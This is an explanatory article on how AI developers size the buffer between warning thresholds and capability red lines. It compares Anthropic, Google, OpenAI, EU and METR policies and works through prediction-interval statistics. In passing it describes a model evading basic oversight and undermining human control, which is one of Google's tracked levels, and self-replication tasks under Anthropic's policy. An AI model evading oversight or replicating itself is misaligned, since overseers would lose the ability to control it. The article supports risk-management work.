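# Sizing the Safety Buffer Between Warning Thresholds and Capability Red Lines in AI Development

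## What are red lines, warning thresholds and buffers?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish rules for what they will do if a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. Most of these rules use a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company lists the protections it must have ready by the time a model can do it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt a model's development.

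A red line (R) is a capability level that a model must not reach until stated safeguards are in place. Once the safeguards work, the developer may go past it. Campaigners often mean something stricter by the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for limits on universally unacceptable risks, in a tradition that includes the bans on chemical weapons and landmines. The buffer problem is much the same under either meaning, because someone has to stop before the line.

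Most AI developers set red lines by capability, which they use as a stand-in for the risk of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares this approach with setting thresholds by risk itself or by the amount of computation used in training. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI has no such record. Training computation is easy to measure, but better methods keep producing capable models with less of it. Capability is easier to measure than risk and tracks risk more closely than computation does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes developers using capability in place of risk.

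The warning threshold, A, is a lower level at which the developer must act. The buffer, b, is the distance between them:

b = R − A

less capable → warning threshold (A) → buffer (b) → red line (R) → more capable

If the red line R is 100 points on some capability scale and the warning threshold A is 90, the buffer is 10 points. Names vary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the red line a "critical capability level" and the warning threshold an "alert threshold", which Google sets "marginally earlier". Chinese researchers speak of a "yellow line" below the red one, as in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). Some lower tiers are not warning thresholds. Google's "tracked capability levels", for example, mark smaller harms that matter whether or not anything worse is near.

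A buffer also needs a unit, which can be points on a capability index (one score per model, estimated statistically from many benchmarks), months of expected progress, or effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles the computation for its next model and uses methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Because effective compute grows by multiplication, developers state the buffer as a ratio and subtract on a logarithmic scale: b = log R − log A. In base-10 logarithms, a sixfold buffer is about 0.78.

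### Why not stop at the red line itself?

A developer that sets no buffer and plans to stop training when a model reaches the red line, R, may pass R before noticing, because developers don't measure capability continuously. They train models in a few large sizes, and testing a half-trained model takes effort. A serious test can also be slow, because testers may first have to train the model further to bring out what it can do. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives these reasons for a buffer.

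Under that policy, Anthropic planned a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning threshold, A, at one test and has reached just under 4A by the next. The red line is at 6A, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) while the testers do their work. With a threefold buffer, the same model could have crossed the red line before anybody tested it again.

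*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes why it is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a red line. A red line such as "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" is abstract, so someone has to decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about how to make a pathogen, and hope that the score tracks the ability they worry about. A test can place two models on opposite sides of the red line when both are actually on the same side.

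Some of this error makes models look safer than they are, because it comes from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers did not try the right technique, which other people may later find. The Google DeepMind researchers cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who gave models tools and better prompting and improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. That result covers one benchmark and older models, so it does not show how large the gap is today. It does show that a score just below R is weak evidence that the model is below R unless there is a record of how hard the testers tried.

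Safeguards also take time to build. If a developer learns at R that it needs much stronger security against theft, that security won't be ready in time, even if the test was perfect.

### Measured and forecast triggers

A developer can act on a measurement or a forecast. A measured trigger gives a warning when an existing model scores above A, while a forecast trigger gives one when somebody predicts that the next model will come too close to R, possibly before that model exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) draws the same distinction, noting that testers can interact with an existing model but must infer a future model's abilities from its predecessors.

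*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a forecast trigger would work. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models, both those from earlier runs and the small experimental ones that lead up to the new model. It examines how dangerous abilities change with scale and extrapolates to the planned run. If the result is worrying enough, it delays the run. Once training starts, it tests the new model at regular intervals, so the measured trigger applies again.

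Safety policies give different weight to capability forecasts. Anthropic's 2023 policy included an internal forecast before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board, and it triggered no automatic action. OpenAI's rules for the most dangerous tier can be triggered by a forecast alone, since they cover models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" that level, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the non-profit SaferAI. The template policy in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is the strictest of the three. It requires a developer to write a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence, that its next increase in scale will not take a model past a hazardous level without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer may train only up to the scale that the safety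 case covers. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so one that cannot predict what its next model will do must stop the run, whereas under an ordinary forecast trigger it would receive no warning and continue.

Even a measured trigger relies on an implicit forecast. A developer who keeps training a model that scores just under A is assuming that capability will rise by less than b before the next test. Google makes this assumption explicit, since its alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Forecast quality therefore matters under both triggers, and a developer who distrusts forecasts cannot avoid them by relying on tests alone.

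Forecast error is a model's actual capability minus its predicted capability. If the forecast was 88 points and the model reaches 95, the error is +7. Positive errors are the dangerous ones here, because the model is more capable than anyone planned for. Forecasters can express their uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain one future observation with a stated probability, such as "between 80 and 96, with 90% probability". If the red line is at 100, this interval is much more useful than a forecast of "about 88".

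### Four outcomes

Either the developer gets a warning in time or it does not, and either the model would cross R or it would not.

| | The model would cross R | The model would not cross R |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | Correct warning: the developer can prepare or stop | False alarm: the developer pays for delay it did not need |
| No warning in time | Miss: the model crosses R before the safeguards are ready | Correct silence: work continues |

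A late warning counts as a miss, and some triggers are defined so that they always come late. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes a threshold that requires AI progress to run at five times its earlier pace for several months. By the time anyone can confirm this, the post argues, about three years' worth of progress has already happened. (Seven months at five times the old pace is 35 months of progress, so the figure is right if "several" means seven.) A small buffer below such a line does little good unless the warning threshold A depends on something that changes earlier.

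Widening the buffer reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In a hypothetical example, the red line R is 100 points, and a developer plans three models with forecast scores of 88, 92 and 96. Each model's actual score is equally likely to differ from its forecast by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10 points, which gives fifteen equally likely cases. The model crosses R in three of them, once with a forecast of 92 and twice with a forecast of 96. The developer gets a warning whenever the forecast is at or above the warning threshold A.

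| Buffer | Warning threshold | Misses | Correct warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 98 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 95 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 90 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 points | 85 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

In the last row, widening the buffer from 10 points to 15 prevents no further misses and adds five false alarms. No buffer eliminates both misses and false alarms, because the model with a forecast of 96 crosses the red line in some cases and stays below it in others, and the developer cannot tell in advance which will happen.

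Better forecasts make it possible to catch every crossing with fewer false alarms. If every error in the example is halved, the worst surprise is +5 and only one case in fifteen crosses R. A 5-point buffer catches that case with four false alarms, whereas catching every crossing under the old forecasts produced seven. Because the buffer depends so much on the size and shape of forecast errors, the usual calculation starts from them and from the tolerated miss probability, alpha, which the designer accepts at each decision.

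People disagree about whether misses or false alarms are the greater concern. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one AI researcher worried that red lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. This is a fair concern about false alarms, but it is hard to check against experience. If a developer halts a run after a warning, nobody finds out whether the finished model would have crossed R. Many false alarms are therefore never discovered, while misses can become apparent.

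### What a warning can lead to

The mildest response to a crossed warning threshold is to recheck the test or the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* allowed for more precise tests instead of pausing work. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training first, then check whether the test had been too cautious and, if so, write new tests and continue. Google may move an alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

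Moving A after the alarm is sensible when the first test was crude, but it also lets a developer cheat by making any correct warning look like a false alarm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on thresholds while designing the test, before there are results to dispute, and that they test both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it.

Beyond more testing, the right response depends on what the red line protects against. Thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as soon as they exist, so security has to improve before training goes further. Customers can misuse a model only once it is released. OpenAI's policy reflects this difference. At its "High" level, safeguards against misuse must be ready before deployment, while at its "Critical" level, developers also need safeguards during development, whatever the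 release plans. A company can therefore finish the training run and hold the model back at "High", but it may have to stop the run at "Critical", where a false alarm does far more harm.

A developer can delay a model's general release and still give restricted access to it. Google did this in September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download cannot restrict access after release, because they cannot take the model back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that such developers should set their pre-release triggers more conservatively, which in practice means a lower A and a wider buffer.

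Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, set out a response for each of three risk zones. Below the yellow line, a developer deploys as usual and keeps monitoring. Between the yellow and red lines, it strengthens safeguards and controls deployment. Past the red line, it suspends development, deployment or both. Shevlane and colleagues add that a developer who doubts that the planned model will be safe could take the less drastic step of training a smaller or otherwise weaker one.

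METR's template calls for the developer to halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting its evaluations, that security matches the model's capabilities. The halt lasts until the developer can confirm this. Anthropic's 2023 plan for a model that had already passed the line during training was to lock down access to the weights immediately and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete the weights.

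## What buffers have AI developers and regulators adopted?

Anthropic (2023) and then Google each published a number for the buffer and dropped that number in the next major version of its policy. Since then, both companies have described the buffer's width in words, if at all.

| Policy | When an assessment is due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x in effective compute |
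| Google, version 1.0 (May 2024) | Every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (as an aim) | At least 6x in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After 4x in effective compute or six months | Model must be "sufficiently" far below the red line |
| Google, version 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly" | No number |
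| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much stronger models | None stated |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after large gains in later versions | Warning threshold "marginally earlier" than the red line |

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Its own models were at ASL-2, and the red line was the point where a model would need the stronger protections of ASL-3. A model reached it if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

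A model also counted as ASL-3 if it could do these things only after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. This puts part of the safety margin inside the red line itself, because a model counts as having crossed the line if somebody else could cheaply push it across.

The policy required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required one every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools. The sixfold buffer suits the compute-based tests much better than the three-month tests. In principle effective compute includes gains from fine-tuning, but Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as a model's error in predicting text. Better tools and prompts can make a model more dangerous without changing that error.

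Anthropic's only stated reason for choosing a buffer of six is that six is larger than four. That rules out a buffer of four or less, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose six rather than five or ten. It also doesn't take into account forecast error or a tolerated probability of a miss.

The policy also treated sixfold as an upper limit. Anthropic could replace an overly cautious test and continue training only if the test had created a buffer of more than sixfold and the model was not close to the red line. If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. This procedure could narrow a buffer that was too wide, but Anthropic would discover that a buffer was too narrow only after something had gone wrong. If a model had already passed the red line in training, Anthropic would investigate the failure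 and then change the policy, for example by testing more often.

If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model, because of the buffer. But the same sixfold margin had to cover both growth between tests and weak elicitation, so if growth used up most of it, little would remain to cover weak elicitation. Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a wider buffer to allow for the pace of improvement after training.

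The sixfold buffer works only if testers can tell when a model is six times short of the red line. To set the pass mark, they have to know how a dangerous ability grows with effective compute, up to a level that no model has reached. Anthropic's (2026) policy page includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version of its policy. According to the review, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

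Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That judgement may well have been right, but in at least one domain nobody knew whether the buffer was sixfold. Anthropic, which had chosen that figure, was the first to report this.

### From six to "sufficiently"

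Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024. It explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence, though it still called this an aspirational goal. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time-based one from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well. This is a reasonable trade, but Anthropic did not mention that a longer interval needs a wider buffer, unless the better tests make up the difference, because a model can improve more in six months than in three.

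Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would first run a preliminary check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard if automated tests in areas such as coding and science indicated a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured that accumulation in calendar time because it had no better measure.

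A notably more capable model then went through a full assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. The testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a red line "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic included some headroom in the assessment, particularly in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief stole it and improved it over the following months. It called these effects very difficult to estimate and gave no figure for the headroom.

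If the testers could not show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the red line. The buffer therefore widens when the evidence is poor. Under the 2023 policy, developers would have aimed for a sixfold buffer however good their tests were, whereas under version 2.2 a developer with crude tests would have to put the safeguards in place earlier because it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic expected a period, possibly a long one, in which it could not show that its models were near a red line but could not rule out the risk either.

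The vaguer rule is better in that respect, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided what counted as "sufficiently" far, and an outsider who disagreed had no number to cite.

Anthropic kept two other measures that act as buffers. One allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just barely below a red line. For example, if testers believe that a model is a threefold increase short of the line, a fourfold run could cross it, while a twofold run would leave some room. Shortening the step protects against the same miss as lowering the warning threshold, A, and does not affect models that are far from the line.

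The other device was a checkpoint, a separate and more easily tested ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For the automation of AI research, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do these tasks, and it would then start testing for the full red line. With a checkpoint, the developer doesn't have to convert a test score into a distance from the red line. But nobody knows how far above the checkpoint the red line is, and the gap could last years or only until the next model.

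### Anthropic's third version

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to following on its own. Anthropic has replaced testing at fixed steps of effective compute with a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate discussion when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significant extra risks.

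The new table of thresholds has no warning level set at a stated distance below each red line. For the automation of research, Anthropic wrote that "it may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder consequences. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still includes this remark, but Anthropic has not added any such thresholds.

Part of the reason is that the red lines proved unclear. In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly approached a red line but nobody can establish whether it has crossed it. In biology, for example, the company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results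 were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

In these cases Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which is sensible and changes how the buffer has to be measured. The formula b = R − A treats the red line, R, as a point. If R could lie anywhere in a wide zone, a developer who wants to avoid missing a crossing has to measure the buffer from the bottom of the zone, and a model may stay in that zone for a long time.

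The later revisions mostly concern the red lines themselves. Version 3.0 placed the line for automated AI research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers. By version 3.4, Anthropic had two tests for this line. One is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether progress is twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without major help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

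The second test is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.3 also redefined the line for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.2 dealt with outside review of the risk reports and briefings for the trust that helps oversee the company. Each redefinition moves R, so a developer with a numeric buffer would have to recalculate the buffer each time.

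The second test in version 3.4 provides some early warning because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough to trigger it. The company does not state how confident the forecast has to be.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's first number was also six, but it meant something different. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised tests that it was "confident" a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase, or within three months of fine-tuning, of a red line. Unlike Anthropic's buffer, Google's therefore had a stated size in both effective compute and fine-tuning time. But Google promised a buffer only as wide as the interval between tests, and guaranteed no additional margin for the time that testing takes. Google roughly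 estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Google's definition is nearly statistical. It requires confidence that a model will pass the test while still at least sixfold short of the line, but it doesn't specify how much confidence. With a figure such as 95%, and a record of how often models had passed similar tests too late, a team could have calculated the pass mark. Without that figure, two careful teams could set very different pass marks and both be following the policy.

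In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google dropped both figures and introduced the term "alert threshold". It said it would regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also wrote that it had chosen its red lines conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. As with Anthropic's 1% rule, some of the margin may be built into the red line, which makes that margin hard to measure and easy to count twice.

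Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if capabilities have risen enough to undermine its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Smaller checks at the end of fine-tuning runs help it decide. The amount of progress between full assessments therefore depends on the release schedule, so a buffer that is large enough for one gap may be far too small for the next.

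An alert threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also use expert judgement and other information. Besides resetting the threshold after a premature alert, Google may adjust it or test more often if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

Adjusting the buffer for the pace of progress is a good idea, because a 10-point buffer lasts ten months if models gain a point a month but only five if they gain two. But Google gives no rule for when to adjust or by how much, and the word "may" leaves it free not to.

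Google also gives a reason for treating some red lines differently from others. Outsiders may try much harder than Google's own testers did to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so its tests have to be conservative. But Google doubts that anyone else will put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so for that red line it may just measure how much its models accelerate its own work. If Google is right, the buffer for biological weapons needs an allowance for weak elicitation that the buffer for AI research can mostly do without.

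The wording of that red line, however, has changed in the other direction. Google's version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, and gave a doubling as the example. Version 3.1 covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, and drops the example. No one can establish that a model has crossed such a line until progress has sped up, so all of the early warning must come from the alert threshold, which has no numerical value.

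### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark smaller harms and are not warning thresholds. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomes them as an earlier layer of risk management because each has its own risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the smaller harm.

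Google has set two such levels so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google then periodically reassesses the risk from that model, including the risk from using it inside the company.

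The weapons tier could still serve as an early sign. It concerns the same kinds of attacker as the red line above it, and a model will probably be able to help with a smaller attack before it can help with a catastrophic one, though it is impossible to tell from the policy how much earlier. According to the review in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The alert thresholds also apply only to the red lines, so the new tier has no stated buffer.

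### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no numeric buffer below its red lines either. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic or Google chose.

The early warning in its later rules comes from the provision for models that are "forecasted to reach" the most dangerous tier. The buffer could be very wide or almost nonexistent, because the provision doesn't specify how far ahead to forecast or how likely a model must be to reach that tier. A company that acts on a 10% chance within a year will stop much sooner than one that waits for a 90% chance within a month.

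### The European code and METR's templates

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable.

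The measure gives no figure for the margin but lists factors it should take into account, including capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around. These factors cover more than the distance between A and R, since a company can be right about how capable its model is and still need the margin because its safeguards fail.

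Measure 1.1 also requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A range is far more useful than a single date for setting a buffer because a developer needs to know the earliest plausible crossing date as well as the most likely one. However, the Code does not require developers to turn the estimate into a warning threshold.

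METR (2025) publishes a sample framework with language that companies can adapt, including a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". METR cautions that the sample does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The sample is a guide to what a policy should cover, but a company that copies it still has to decide how large its safety buffer should be.

METR's template for smaller developers, which requires a safety case before each increase in scale, uses cheap benchmarks as a first alarm so that a small company doesn't have to run expensive tests on models that are nowhere near a red line. Anthropic similarly suggested in 2023 starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running the thorough one only if the model did well. If the first test in such a sequence fails to flag a model that it should, nobody runs the better one. Even if the later tests are excellent,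 the first therefore needs a wide buffer, and a low score on it should be enough to trigger further testing.

### No buffer comes from measured forecast error

None of these rules derives its buffer from measured forecast error. Anthropic based its figure of six on its earlier choice of four, and Google did not explain how it arrived at six. The EU Code comes closest because it lists past accuracy among the things a margin should reflect, but it gives no formula for this and leaves the choice of margin to each company.

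To derive a buffer this way, a developer needs a record of forecasts written in advance and of how the models then performed. Anthropic came close to creating one. At each full assessment under version 2.2, its staff had to forecast how much elicitation might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. The company could then have compared each forecast with the next round's results, and after several rounds it would have had at least a rough idea of how large its forecasting errors tend to be. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. But version 2.2 did not require anyone to score them afterwards, and version 3.0 does not include such a forecast in its list of what a risk report must contain.

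The timelines under the EU Code could now provide a similar record, measured in months, if companies keep their old estimates and compare them with the dates their models reach each tier.

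## How is a buffer calculated from forecast error?

### The basic rule

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score m on some capability scale. The model's actual score will be m plus an error. The simplest calculation treats this error as a draw from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of sigma. The error then has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one sigma of zero, and about a 95% chance of falling within two.

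The model crosses the red line, R, if its error is larger than R − m, the distance between the forecast and the line. In a normal distribution, the chance of an error more than z standard deviations above zero depends only on z. The developer therefore chooses a tolerated miss probability, alpha, looks up the matching z, and checks that the distance is at least that many standard deviations:

R − m ≥ z × sigma

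This means the forecast can be no higher than R − z × sigma, which is the warning threshold, A, so the buffer is:

b = z × sigma

The z values below come from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*, and the last column applies them to forecasts with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Tolerated miss probability (alpha) | z | Buffer if sigma is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
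| 10% | 1.282 | 5.1 points |
| 5% | 1.645 | 6.6 points |
| 1% | 2.326 | 9.3 points |

Cutting alpha tenfold, from 10% to 1%, widens the buffer by only about 80%, because large errors are rare under a bell curve. If real errors have heavier tails, the 1% buffer falls short by more than the 10% buffer does.

Alpha is the chance of a miss for a model whose forecast is exactly at A, and models with lower forecasts are safer. With R at 100, a sigma of 4 and an alpha of 5%, A is 93.4. A model with a forecast of 88 would cross R only if the forecast were too low by at least three standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1 in 700.

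### Why the bound has only one side

Forecasters usually publish two-sided intervals, but only the upper end matters for the buffer, because a model that turns out weaker than expected does not cross the red line. A 90% interval from 80 to 96 leaves a 5% probability below 80 and 5% above 96. If the central forecast is 88, a buffer that leaves a 5% chance of a miss is 8 points, the distance from 88 to 96.

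The top of a 95% interval is easily mistaken for the 5% bound. It uses a z of 1.960 and leaves only 2.5% above it, so the buffer comes out about 19% wider than the designer intended. The wider buffer is safer, but it causes more false alarms than the designer chose to accept. The US Environmental Protection Agency's manual for monitoring groundwater, *Unified Guidance* (2009), also uses one-sided upper limits for most pollutants, with an exception for measurements such as acidity, where a change in either direction is a bad sign.

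### Bias and growth between tests

If forecasts tend to be too low, the developer should add the average shortfall to the buffer (or to the forecast, but not to both). With an average shortfall of 2 points and a sigma of 4, the 5% buffer becomes 8.6 points.

A measured trigger needs a similar addition for the growth expected before the next test, g:

b = g + z × sigma

This formula also shows how accurate Anthropic's tests had to be for its sixfold buffer of 2023 to work. In the worst case, growth between tests left only a factor of 1.5 for error, or 0.18 in base-10 logarithms. Dividing by 1.645 gives the largest sigma that keeps the chance of a miss at 5%, which is about 0.11. The testers therefore had to place a model on the scale with a typical error of no more than about 30%. Anthropic's own review in 2024 suggests that they could not measure that accurately.

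### The trend and the next model

In practice, the developer has to estimate sigma. A common way is to plot the scores of past models against their dates, fit a straight line by regression, and extend the line to the date of the next model.

The forecast can then be wrong in two ways. The trend line may be in the wrong place, because a few models are not enough to fix its height and slope. Even if the line is right, the next model may land above it, as about half of past models did. A confidence interval for the trend covers only the first kind of error. The buffer should be based on a prediction interval, which covers both, because an individual model can cross R while the trend is still below it.

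Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a lesson in an online statistics course, uses data on latitude and skin cancer deaths to explain how a prediction interval differs from a confidence interval. Suppose the average death rate at 40 degrees north were known to be exactly 150 per 10 million people, with a standard deviation of 20 between places. The confidence interval for the average would have no width, but about 5% of places at that latitude would still fall outside the range from 110 to 190. A prediction interval has to cover this scatter between individual cases, so it stays wide even when more data shrinks the confidence interval almost to nothing.

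The shaded band around a trend line in a published chart is often a confidence interval. Its top edge can be far too low to use as an upper bound on the next model when setting a buffer.

For a forecast at date x₀, the one-sided buffer from a regression is:

b = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of past models, s is the standard deviation of their scores around the line, x̄ is the average of their dates, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those dates from x̄. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line. The term 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the developer forecasts. Leaving out the 1 gives the formula for a confidence interval.

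The multiplier t replaces z because s is only an estimate. With few models, s may be too small by chance, so the t-distribution gives larger multipliers. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n − 2 for a straight line because both the height and the slope must be estimated. With six degrees of freedom, t is 1.943 for an alpha of 5% and 3.143 for 1%.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has released eight models, one each quarter. Their scores on a capability index follow a trend line that rises 3 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2 points around it. The red line is at 100. The developer wants to know whether it can safely train a model due six months after the last one, which has a forecast score of 93 on the trend line.

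If the quarters are numbered 1 to 8, the average date is 4.5 and Sxx is 42. The new model is due in quarter 10, which is 5.5 quarters after the average. The value under the square root is 1 + 0.125 + 30.25/42, or about 1.845, and its square root is 1.358. Multiplying by s gives a standard error of 2.72 points. The 5% buffer is 1.943 × 2.72, or about 5.3 points, and the 1% buffer is 3.143 × 2.72, or about 8.5 points.

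| Method | 10% buffer | 5% buffer | 1% buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule, z × s | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Confidence bound for the trend | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Prediction bound for the next model | 3.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Whether a forecast of 93 triggers a warning depends on the alpha the developer chose. The chance of crossing R at that forecast is about 2%. The developer gets a warning with an alpha of 1%, which sets the warning threshold at 91.5, but not with an alpha of 5%, which sets it at 94.7.

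The naive rule gives buffers that are much too small. For a forecast at the threshold, a developer who uses 3.3 points as a 5% buffer accepts a miss probability of about 14%, and one who uses 4.7 points as a 1% buffer accepts about 7%. The shortfall is larger for the 1% buffer because, with so few models, t exceeds z by much more at 1% than at 5%.

More data would shrink the buffers. With twenty quarterly models and the same scatter, they would fall to 3.9 points at 5% and 5.7 at 1%. They could never fall below the naive 3.3 and 4.7, which would be needed even if the developer knew the trend perfectly. But twenty quarterly models take about five years to collect, and few people would expect AI to have improved along one straight line for that long.

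The buffer grows slowly as the forecast looks further ahead. The 5% buffer is 4.9 points for a model due three months after the last one and 6.1 points for a model due a year after. A designer should be suspicious of this slow growth, because the formula allows for error in estimating the slope but not for a change in the slope itself. Penn State also lists two conditions that are hard for a capability forecast to meet. The new point should lie within the range where the fitted model applies, but a forecast always lies past the last data point. The errors must also be close to normally distributed, which matters much more for a prediction interval than for a confidence interval.

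A developer who uses the same trend line for several models also needs a wider buffer, because each model adds another chance of a miss. EPA explains that the multiplier has to reflect how many future measurements the limit is meant to contain. A simple, slightly cautious method is to divide alpha among the models. If the developer in the example plans five models for the same quarter and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them crosses R without warning, it can allow each model a 1% chance, which widens the buffer from 5.3 points to 8.5.

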